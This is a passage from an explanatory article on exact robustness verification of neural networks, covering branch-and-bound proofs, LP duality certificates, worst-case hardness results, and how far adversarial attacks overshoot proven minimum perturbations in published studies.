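so the relaxed margin is at least $0.9 - x - (0.65 - x) = 0.25$ everywhere in the range. The relaxation admits more than the network can do, and even so class B never catches up. One linear programme has ruled out every adversarial input within 0.15.

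### Why a closed branch has a short proof

Solving a linear programme can take many thousands of arithmetic steps, but checking its lower bound takes very few. The trick is to multiply some of the constraints by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up. For the "on" branch of the example:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $d + x \geq 0.5$ (distance) | 1 | $d + x \geq 0.5$ |
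| $x + 6y \geq 0.9$ (B scores at least as high as A) | 0.2 | $0.2x + 1.2y \geq 0.18$ |
| $-x - y \geq -0.4$ (ReLU is on, so $y \leq z$) | 1.2 | $-1.2x - 1.2y \geq -0.48$ |
| Sum | | $d \geq 0.2$ |

Every term except $d$ cancels, so the three constraints imply that the distance is at least 0.2, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers. In the "off" branch, adding the constraints $d - x \geq -0.5$, $x + 6y \geq 0.9$ and $-y \geq 0$ with multipliers 1, 1 and 6 gives $d \geq 0.4$.

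In general, write the linear programme as minimising $c^\top v$ subject to $Av \geq b$. If $w \geq 0$ and $A^\top w = c$, then every permitted $v$ satisfies

$$c^\top v = w^\top A v \geq w^\top b,$$

so $w^\top b$ is a lower bound. Looking for the $w$ that gives the highest such bound is another linear programme, called the dual. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that the best $w$ gives exactly the original minimum whenever there is one. So each lower bound that a solver gets from a linear programme has a proof consisting of one number per constraint.

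A similar proof shows that a branch has no solution. It relies on the Farkas lemma, which *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) uses to check verifiers' answers. By this lemma, if the constraints contradict each other, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives an impossible statement, such as $0 \geq 1$. In the search within 0.15, combining five copies of $y \leq 0.05a$ with one copy each of $y \leq 0.65 - x - 0.25a$ and $x + 6y \geq 0.9$ gives $0.9 \leq 0.65$.

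A proof for the whole problem is then the tree of splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) explains that if the tree is valid, only the linear programmes at its leaves need checking. It also shows how to flatten the tree into a list of statements that a simple program can check in order. Solvers also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed problem don't. The proof must justify these too. For instance, if $a_1 + a_2 \leq 1.6$ and both variables are whole numbers, then $a_1 + a_2 \leq 1$.

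### A search on a real digit

The tutorial for MIPVerify, the software that Tjeng and colleagues released, prints the solver's log for a small MNIST network. The task is to find the smallest L∞ change that makes the network label an image of a "7" as a "9". The programme has 60 yes/no variables, and the commercial solver Gurobi works on it as follows:

| Nodes explored | Time (s) | Upper bound | Lower bound |
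|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4967 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.2051 | 0 |
| 360 | 12 | 0.1309 | 0 |
| 810 | 24 | 0.0696 | 0 |
| 892 | 27 | 0.0574 | 0.0045 |
| 1,148 | 32 | 0.0565 | 0.0208 |
| 1,255 | 34 | 0.0461 | 0.0255 |
| 1,734 | 40 | 0.0461 | 0.0324 |
| 2,020 | 43 | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

The lower bound stays at 0 for more than 800 nodes, as it did at the root of the one-ReLU example. The solver finds the nearest adversarial example at node 1,255, but by then it has proved only that none lies within 0.0255. The other 765 nodes produce no closer example and only close the remaining branches. In total, the solver explores 2,020 nodes, compared with about $10^{18}$ possible patterns.

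The final upper bound can be checked by running the altered image through the network and measuring its distance from the original. The lower bound has the same value, but checking it requires going through the whole search tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that does this for a verifier's proof tree by visiting every node and computing the linear combinations at the leaves. This is much simpler than the original search and doesn't require information about how the verifier chose its splits.

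Some solvers can write such a proof to a file. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an open-source solver whose file contains the best solution, the claimed bounds and an encoding of the tree. The file does not cover presolving, the simplifications the solver makes before the search begins, so a mistake there could still make the lower bound wrong. MIPVerify's results for the digit above include the altered image and the solver's status, but no multipliers. Without a checkable proof, anyone who uses 0.0461 as a lower bound has to trust the solver.

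### Stopping early

A search that stops early still gives an upper and a lower bound on the smallest perturbation. The upper bound comes from the best example found so far. The lower bound is the lowest bound among the open branches, and it holds because the unfinished tree still covers every possible input. How useful these bounds are depends on when the search stops. With a ten-second limit, the run above shows only that the minimum lies between 0 and 0.205, and an attack could have supplied the upper bound. If the run is set to stop once the lower bound passes 0.02, it ends after 29 seconds and shows that the minimum lies between 0.0208 and 0.0538.

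Gurobi's "optimal" status can mislead, because it means only that the optimality gap is below a chosen fraction of the upper bound, 0.01% by default. The tutorial also sets this fraction to 40%, and the search then stops with bounds of 0.0290 and 0.0461 but still reports "optimal". The image found was in fact the nearest one, but the proof at that point did not rule out an adversarial example at 0.03. The two bounds are therefore a more reliable guide than the status to what has been proved.

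### Bisecting on distance

One can also find the minimum by repeatedly running a complete verifier that only decides whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance. Carlini and colleagues did this with Reluplex, an early verifier that splits ReLUs only when it has to. They tracked the distance of the closest known adversarial example, initially from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the largest distance at which the verifier had ruled out any example, initially 0. At each step they ran the verifier at a distance between the two. They lowered the upper number if it found an example and raised the lower one if it proved that none exists, until the two were within 0.001 of each other.

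On the one-ReLU network, the attack supplies a starting upper bound of 0.4. The first query, at 0.2, finds the tie at $x = 0.3$. The second, at 0.1, needs no branching because $x$ stays at or above 0.4, where the ReLU is always off. The third, at 0.15, is the one that the relaxation alone settled earlier. Six more queries bring the gap between the upper and lower bounds below 0.001. The final proof needs only the nearest example found and the "no" answer at the largest distance, since the other answers only helped to find these two.

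Bisection makes more ReLUs stable because every query confines the input to a small region. In the MIPVerify tutorial, proving that no image within 0.03 of the "7" becomes a "9" takes 0.6 seconds, whereas finding the minimum of 0.0461 with no limit on the perturbation's size takes about 41 seconds. But the queries get harder as they approach the true minimum from below, because the margin gets close to zero and a loose relaxation can no longer rule out a change of label. A limit also helps the minimising solver, which took 14 seconds to find the same minimum when the perturbation was limited to 0.05.

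### What makes a search long

The experiment by Tjeng and colleagues that removed one improvement at a time, at an L∞ budget of 0.1, also recorded the number of nodes. Each image had a limit of 1,200 seconds:

| Version of the programme | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Images that hit the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear programmes for every bound, without trying interval arithmetic first | 1.91 | 0 | 0% |
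| Bounds computed over all valid images | 650 | 65 | 0.47% |
| One symmetric bound $M$ in place of $l$ and $u$ | 1,279 | 105 | 3% |

The solver solves one linear programme per node. Dividing the solving times by the node counts gives roughly 0.04 seconds per node for the complete version and 0.09 to 0.10 for the two slow ones. The time per node about doubled, while the number of nodes rose several hundredfold. The second row serves as a check, since its encoding is as tight as the complete version's and the number of nodes did not change. These figures come from one network, trained to be easy to certify, so the size of the effect may be unusual.

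The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to the cost. Tjeng and colleagues' figures for four MNIST networks at the same budget show this:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Mean nodes | Most nodes for one image | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 1.91 | 1,387 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on PGD examples | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 50,360 | 136 |
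| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 8.2 | 20,784 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different relaxation | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 29,887 | 312 |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two had about the same number of unstable ReLUs, so that number cannot fully explain the solve times either. One difference is that the solver could eliminate about seven of the ten labels in advance for the large network and none for the small one. The averages also hide large differences between images. For the small convolutional network in the first row, over 95% of the images needed no branching, while a few needed hundreds of nodes.

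Faster linear programming would shorten the work at each node but would not reduce the number of nodes. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts this among the two big open problems in optimisation. Its benefit to branch and bound is limited because halving the time per node only halves the total time, while each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of nodes.

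### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The search has to branch only because the network contains ReLUs, which let it imitate logic. If every layer were linear, the problem would be a single linear programme, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions for such networks can therefore be solved in polynomial time.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact construction that turns a logical formula into a ReLU network. The formula has $m$ clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other", and each variable becomes one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, three ReLUs each contribute ⅓ when their part of the clause is true, and a fourth subtracts any surplus over ⅓. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly ⅓ to the output, and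 an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to a true/false assignment never lowers the output, so the output can reach $m/3$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether one exists is 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, so showing that no adversarial example exists within a given distance is coNP-complete. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. In both of these problems, the short proof is an adversarial example. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* points out that if robustness also always had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open question, and most theorists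 expect that they are not. A cleverer method than branch and bound would therefore probably not make lower bounds as easy to check as upper bounds.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Soltanalian proves that hard cases also remain when random noise is added to every weight: no exact verifier is fast on average for every such network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The theorem is about networks built to be hard, and Soltanalian says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

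One might settle for an approximate answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved a limit on this too. For the L1 distance, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true minimum, where $n$ is the number of neurons. Their proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input, and the network's output turns positive only when every element belongs to some set whose input is close to 1. Starting from all zeros, the smallest L1 change that flips the output is then roughly the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate. (The construction needs neurons for the sets as well as the elements, so I would not lean on the exact constant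 in front of $\ln n$. The conclusion that no fixed factor is achievable survives.)

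## How close attacks come to the proven minimum

The hardness results concern networks built to be difficult, so they don't show how far attacks overshoot the minimum on ordinarily trained models. Researchers measure this by running an attack and an exact solver on the same inputs and comparing the two distances. Because the solver has to finish, the experiments are limited to tree ensembles and very small neural networks. On the neural networks, good attacks overshoot the minimum by between 2% and 20% on average, and by 40% or more on some images.

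### Tree ensembles

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no questions, each about one feature, such as "is this pixel below 0.4?". The last answer leads to a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total gives the label. A slight change to a pixel normally changes none of the answers, so the total is constant around almost every input. Its gradient there is zero, so gradient-based attacks can't use it to choose a perturbation.

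Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the exact minimum with a mixed-integer programme. Their encoding is easiest to see on a small case. Take two pixels and two trees:

- Tree A gives −1 if $x_1 < 0.6$, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives −2 if $x_1 < 0.4$. Otherwise it gives +2 if $x_2 < 0.5$, and −1 if not.

The input (0.2, 0.8) gets −1 from tree A and −2 from tree B, a total of −3. We want the nearest input with a positive total.

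Each question gets a yes/no variable: $p$ for $x_1 < 0.4$, $q$ for $x_1 < 0.6$ and $r$ for $x_2 < 0.5$. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the input ends there, $a_1, a_2$ for tree A and $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for tree B. The constraints are

$$
\begin{aligned}
& p \leq q && \text{(a pixel below 0.4 is also below 0.6)} \\
& a_1 = q, \quad a_2 = 1 - q && \text{(tree A)} \\
& b_1 = p, \quad b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 1, \quad b_2 \leq r \leq 1 - b_3 && \text{(tree B)} \\
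& -a_1 + 2a_2 - 2b_1 + 2b_2 - b_3 \geq 0 && \text{(the label changes)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the interval that a pixel falls in affects the total, and the smallest move into another interval ends at the edge nearest the original value. The problem can therefore be written without the pixel values themselves. The smallest change is 0, 0.2 or 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0 or 0.3 for $x_2$, so the L1 distance is $0.4 - 0.2p - 0.2q + 0.3r$.

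There are two sensible ways to change the label. One can raise $x_1$ to 0.6, which gives $2 - 1 = 1$ at an L1 distance of 0.4. Or one can raise $x_1$ to 0.4 and lower $x_2$ to just under 0.5, which gives $-1 + 2 = 1$ at an L1 distance of 0.5. The first is nearest under L1, but the second is nearest under L∞, at 0.3 against 0.4. (Since $x_2$ has to be strictly below 0.5, no input achieves exactly 0.3. Kantchelian and colleagues step over such edges by 0.0001.)

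Unlike the ReLU encoding, this one needs no bounds $l$ and $u$. The leaf variables also don't have to be declared as integers, because the answers to the questions force them to be 0 or 1. The solver therefore branches only on the questions.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven kinds of classifier on distinguishing 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were among the most accurate, with test errors of 0.25% and 0.20%, but fooling them took the smallest perturbations under L1, L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of changed pixels). The perturbation sizes for the trees and the linear classifiers are proven minima, whereas those for a small neural network and a support vector machine come from gradient descent and are only upper bounds. So the trees are certainly more fragile than the linear classifiers on these images, but a better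 attack might have found smaller perturbations for the neural network and reduced its measured advantage over the trees.

As a defence, they retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The solver was still searching the new model after a day, so they reported the closest example it found within an hour. Under L0 the distances went up, but this doesn't prove an improvement because closer examples may exist. Under L1, L2 and L∞ they fell well below the original model's proven minima. Finishing the search could only lower them further, so the retraining made the model easier to fool under those three distances.

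Later researchers adopted the programme as a benchmark, and *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls it the strongest attack available to someone who knows the model. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, used it to measure how far heuristics miss on an MNIST classifier with 200 boosted trees for each digit:

| Method | L∞ distance, as a multiple of the minimum | Time per image (s) |
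|---|---|---|
| Exact programme | 1 | 375 |
| LT-Attack (their own) | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

SignOPT and HSJA use only the classifier's labels and move along the decision boundary towards the original image. For trees, that boundary is shaped like a staircase, and following it can require moving away from the original before getting closer, which these attacks don't do. LT-Attack uses the structure of the trees. It starts from any misclassified input, considers every change that moves the input to a different leaf in a single tree, takes the one that ends nearest the original, and repeats until nothing improves. Its perturbations were still twice the proven minimum on average. Attacks on neural networks come much closer to the minimum, probably because they have a usable gradient.

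### Proven minima for a small neural network

Carlini and colleagues picked ten MNIST images and searched for the nearest example of each of the nine wrong labels, which makes 90 searches for each network and distance. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%. They also trained a second copy of it adversarially. Each search used the Reluplex bisection described earlier, and many ran out of time. Those that finished gave these averages:

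| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack distance | Proven distance | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The L1 searches finished less often, partly because Reluplex needed an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to represent the absolute values. Six searches are too few to support the 34.9% figure, and Carlini and colleagues disregard that row.

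The last column averages the percentage reductions of the individual searches. In the bottom row, the average distance itself fell by only about 1%. For the two figures to differ that much, the attack must have overshot by a larger percentage where the minimum was small.

The bisection's precision of 0.001 is rather coarse for such small distances. It is 2.6% of the average minimum of 0.038, and a quarter of the 0.004 by which the attack overshot that minimum. Because the reported minimum is the upper end of the search's final interval, the true gap may be slightly larger than the table shows. This imprecision hardly matters on the adversarially trained network, where the average minimum is 0.193.

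The 12% average also includes some much larger gaps. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. For an image of a "9" on the adversarially trained network, it was between 21% and 47% closer, depending on the target label. They traced the worst cases to gradient descent starting in the wrong direction and settling in a local minimum, as it does in the one-ReLU example. When they first moved the image a small step towards the proven nearest example, gradient descent then found it. Random steps did not help much, and the right step cannot be identified without the proof.

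If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on that image for the other labels too. The 90 searches are therefore far from 90 independent tests, and ten images are a small sample.

Carlini and colleagues interpret the 12% as support for Mądry and colleagues' hypothesis that gradient attacks are "universal", meaning that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The large misses are compatible with this, since random restarts didn't fix them. But they show that safety from gradient attacks is a weaker property than safety from all attacks.

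### Testing a defence with proven distances

Comparing the two networks tests whether adversarial training makes a network more robust. If the training had only made the attack less effective, the proven minimum distances would not have changed.

Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the L∞ searches. In these cases, the average minimum rose from 0.039 on the ordinary network to 0.165 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also describes this as an improvement "by an average of 423%", which would normally mean a factor of 5.2. The increase is about 320%.) Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can find a smaller perturbation in these 35 cases. In seven of them, however, the adversarially trained network had the smaller minimum, by 12.8% on average, so the training made the network easier to fool on some images.

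The attack alone would have given nearly the same factor here, since its average distance on the 35 cases rose by a factor of 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18. The proof confirmed this estimate.

The factor of 4.2 probably does not hold for all 90 searches. Reluplex tended to finish on the standard network when the minimum was small, and selecting cases with a small starting distance makes the growth look larger. Across all 90, the average attack distance rose from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of only 3.5.

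### An attack that found every minimum

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, built an attack that samples a small share of the ReLUs' possible on/off patterns and solves a separate problem for each. It picks points near the best adversarial example found so far, solves a quadratic programme for the linear region around each point, and keeps any improvement. With their settings, it visits at most 1,531 regions.

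They compared it with three older attacks on the first 50 MNIST test images, under L2, using their own implementation of Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer programme to find the minima. One network had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and the other had layers of 50 and 15. The table gives attack distances as multiples of the proven minimum:

| Attack | 50 units: mean | 50 units: worst | 50 + 15 units: mean | 50 + 15 units: worst |
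|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regions (their own) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to where the boundary would then be. L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used to find the first adversarial examples, came last on the smaller network and second on the larger one, so an attack's rank on one network is a poor guide to its rank on another. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that, because the problem is non-convex, no attack except the exact methods is best everywhere.

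Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS had the best averages, but even in the best case for each, the perturbations were close to the minimum for about 70% of the images and noticeably larger for the rest.

The linear-region attack matched the proven minimum on all 50 images for both networks, in about two seconds per image or less. This is weak evidence that it will do as well on networks too large for the solver. When Croce and Hein ran it on 1,000 images with an adversarially trained network of 1,024 hidden units, about twenty times larger than the first two, the Carlini-Wagner attack beat it by more than 5% on 79 of them. On one image, Carlini-Wagner found an adversarial example at 45% of the linear-region attack's distance. After seven consecutive runs, each starting from the last result, the linear-region attack was ahead on 24 of the 79, but in the worst remaining case its example was still almost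 twice as far away as Carlini-Wagner's.

This does not count against the attack in particular either. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) improved it in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* and found a network on which the older attacks failed far more badly, but they had no proven minima to compare with on networks of that size.

### UG100: forty thousand searches

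Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison, running seven attacks and then MIPVerify on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset they used three architectures and trained each in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an added penalty and pruning to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. This gave nine networks per dataset and about 40,600 searches under L∞. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours, a little over one per search. They published the examples and distances as a dataset called UG100, which anyone can use to test a new attack.

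For each image they took the nearest example that any attack in the pool had found. Its average distance was 4.09% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. These percentages seem to compare average distances, so one should not set them directly against the 12% of Carlini and colleagues, which averages over individual searches. The results for each network vary a good deal:

| Architecture and training | MNIST: solved | MNIST: pool's excess | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: pool's excess |
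|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | 95.4% | 1.51% | 81.2% | 1.62% |
| A, adversarial | 99.6% | 2.48% | 82.5% | 4.42% |
| A, adversarial with stable ReLUs | 82.5% | 2.14% | 92.7% | 0.26% |
| B, standard | 74.6% | 3.38% | 56.3% | 1.44% |
| B, adversarial | 85.7% | 4.34% | 58.9% | 3.17% |
| B, adversarial with stable ReLUs | 75.6% | 4.80% | 81.7% | 1.38% |
| C, standard | 86.2% | 4.52% | 100% | 2.11% |
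| C, adversarial | 97.3% | 8.76% | 100% | 3.10% |
| C, adversarial with stable ReLUs | 95.6% | 4.84% | 100% | 2.35% |

(The letters stand for different architectures in the two datasets.) In all six pairs, the attacks overshot more on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one. Attack distances therefore slightly exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training here. For MNIST architecture C, where the difference is largest, they inflate the ratio between the two networks' distances by about 4%.

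The individual attacks did much worse than the pool. The table below gives each attack's average excess over the minimum and its R², which measures how well a straight line predicts the true distance from the attack's:

| Attack | MNIST: excess | MNIST: R² | CIFAR-10: excess | CIFAR-10: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
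| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

The seventh attack is a variant of PGD with similar results. DeepFool is the best single attack on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst on MNIST. The Brendel-Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, is mediocre on its own on MNIST, but removing it from the pool there raises the excess over the minimum from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack. The perturbations it finds are often very close to the minimum but sometimes far above it, and in those cases the other attacks find smaller ones.

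More computation did not reliably help. Marro and Lombardi also tried attack settings that needed less computation, taking about eight hours on one desktop computer. With these settings, the pool's excess rose slightly on MNIST, to 4.65%, and fell slightly on CIFAR-10, to 2.04%. Brendel-Bethge alone improved from 509% to 51% on CIFAR-10, so its poor result above reflects tuning as much as the attack itself.

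The attacks may do worse with less tuning or on other networks. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months hand-tuning the settings that need more computation, using images they kept out of the comparison. They spent another four months looking for networks accurate enough to be interesting and easy enough for MIPVerify. These networks have between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and those for CIFAR-10 classify only 32% to 56% of images correctly. On the other hand, every attack in the pool dates from 2019 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. AttackBench's scores cannot show whether newer attacks come closer to the proven minimum, because the scores do not use proven minima.

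### The searches that did not finish

MIPVerify failed to prove a minimum for 11.95% of the MNIST cases and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 cases, even with up to two hours for the main run. Marro and Lombardi left these cases out of the averages, and had already removed images on which the solver crashed for any network. The 4.09% and 2.21% therefore cover only cases in which the solver proved a minimum.

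This may make the attacks look closer to the minimum than they are. MIPVerify's search was limited to slightly more than the pool's distance. If that distance was far above the minimum, the limit was loose, and the solver was more likely to run out of time. So, other things being equal, the images on which the attacks did worst were the most likely to drop out.

The figures of Carlini and colleagues show that unfinished cases can differ considerably from finished ones. On their standard network under L∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the 38 searches that finished and 0.063 for all 90, so it must have been about 0.078, nearly twice as far, for the 52 that did not finish. Nobody knows whether the attack's percentage error was also larger in those 52 cases. Carlini and colleagues also published averages over all 90 searches, using the closest example found before time ran out.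 By that measure the attack's excess was only 6.0%, compared with 11.6% for the finished searches. This does not show that the attack did better on the hard cases, because an unfinished search may have stopped long before it reached the minimum.

A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose the attacks overshot by 20% on the missing MNIST cases. The overall excess would then be about

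$$0.88 \times 4.09\% + 0.12 \times 20\% \approx 6\%.$$

That would still be a small average. For CIFAR-10 architecture B with standard training, where the solver finished only 56.3% of the cases, the same assumption raises the excess from 1.44% to about 9.5%. It is mildly reassuring that on CIFAR-10 architecture C, where the solver finished every case, the excess of 2.1% to 3.1% is in line with the other networks. But architecture C is the smallest of the three, with 1,922 parameters, so it may be easier for both the solver and the attacks.

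When a solver runs out of time, it still provides a lower bound on the minimum distance. Dividing the attack's distance by that bound gives the largest factor by which the attack can have overshot the minimum. This limit may be very loose, but including it would let an average cover every image.

### Close, predictable, guaranteed

Marro and Lombardi care more about whether the minimum can be inferred from an attack's result than about whether the attack finds it. For this purpose, an attack that always overshot by exactly 10% would be as useful as an exact solver, because dividing its distance by 1.1 would give the minimum. Their R² values, which average above 0.99 for the pool, measure how well the attacks' results predict the minimum.

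To see the difference, suppose four images have minima of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. An attack that always returns exactly double the minimum has an average excess of 100%, but its R² is 1, and halving its answers gives every minimum. Another attack that returns 0.08 for the first image and the exact minimum for the other three has an average excess of only 15%, but anyone who relied on it would think the first image safe against changes of 0.06. In UG100, uniform noise is surprisingly close to the first pattern. On CIFAR-10, its results are about 13 times the minimum, but its R² is still 0.91.

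Even with an R² of 0.992, the fitted line's typical error is about 9% of the standard deviation of the true distances. That error is small for an image far from the boundary, but for one very close to it, the error may be as large as the distance itself. Accuracy on these close images matters most in a robustness test.

To control the errors directly, Marro and Lombardi fitted a cautious line, placed so that the true distance should fall below it for only 1% of images. On images they had not used for the fit, the share that fell below the line was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% in the other. They propose using such a line in a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input and flags the input if the estimated distance is too small.

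This is an impressive statistical result, and it may be enough for comparing two networks on average. But fitting the line requires proven minima for the same network, so it can only be done where the solver already works. The 1% also applies to images drawn at random from the test set. Someone trying to get past the defence can choose the input, and would look for one on which the attack overshoots the minimum.

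## How many vulnerable inputs attacks miss at a fixed budget

An attack that overshoots the minimum adversarial distortion by a few percent can miss many vulnerable inputs at a fixed perturbation budget. An input is vulnerable if its minimum distortion is at or below the budget. When that minimum is just below the budget, a small overshoot puts the attack's example over the budget, and the input is wrongly counted as robust.

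Take ten inputs with minima of 0.030, 0.060, 0.080, 0.096, 0.097, 0.098, 0.099, 0.120, 0.150 and 0.200, and an attack whose distances are always 5% too large:

| Budget | Vulnerable inputs | Vulnerable inputs the attack finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.14 | 8 | 8 |

At a budget of 0.10, the attack gives an estimated adversarial error of 30%, but the true value is 70%. At the other two budgets, its estimate is correct. In general, an attack that overshoots by a fraction $r$ misses the inputs whose minima lie between $\varepsilon/(1+r)$ and $\varepsilon$, here between 0.0952 and 0.10. The size of the underestimate depends on how many inputs fall in that range. Training a network to resist changes up to $\varepsilon$ may put many inputs there, because on some images the training will fall just short.

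### PGD against exact search on whole test sets

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and their mixed-integer solver on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, which have 10,000 images each, under L∞. They trained some of the networks on PGD examples. The others came from training methods that minimise a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from either a linear or a semidefinite relaxation of the network. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image. The images it showed to be vulnerable give a lower bound on the adversarial error, and adding the images it could not settle gives an upper bound:

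| Network and training | Budget | Error with no attack | PGD | Exact search: lower bound | Exact search: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, linear | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| same architecture, linear | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| same architecture, linear | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| same architecture, linear | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
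| same architecture, PGD examples | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, linear | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| same architecture, linear | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200, PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 500, semidefinite | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
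| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, linear | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, linear | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. On the small MNIST architecture, PGD understated the adversarial error by 0.27 percentage points at a budget of 0.1 and by 9.76 points at 0.4. Among the images that the network classified correctly before any perturbation, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable ones at 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. A different network was trained for each budget, so the budget alone may not explain the increase.

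The misses also affect comparisons between networks. At a budget of 0.3, PGD makes the large MNIST network look 3.0 points better than the small one, but exact search reduces the advantage to about 1.6 points. At 0.1, the two small networks trained in different ways look almost equal under PGD, at 4.10% and 4.11%. Exact search gives 4.38% for one but only bounds of 4.21% and 7.21% for the other, so it is unknown which is more robust.

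The network with a single hidden layer of 500 units is the worst case. The verifier ran out of time on 1,645 images, so the network's adversarial error could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81%. An older verifier designed for this network had certified 372 of those images as robust, and combining the two results lowers the upper bound to 27.09%. When Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first layer's weights and a quarter of the second layer's to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The pruned network is a different classifier, but its narrower range makes me suspect that most of the unresolved images on the original were robust.

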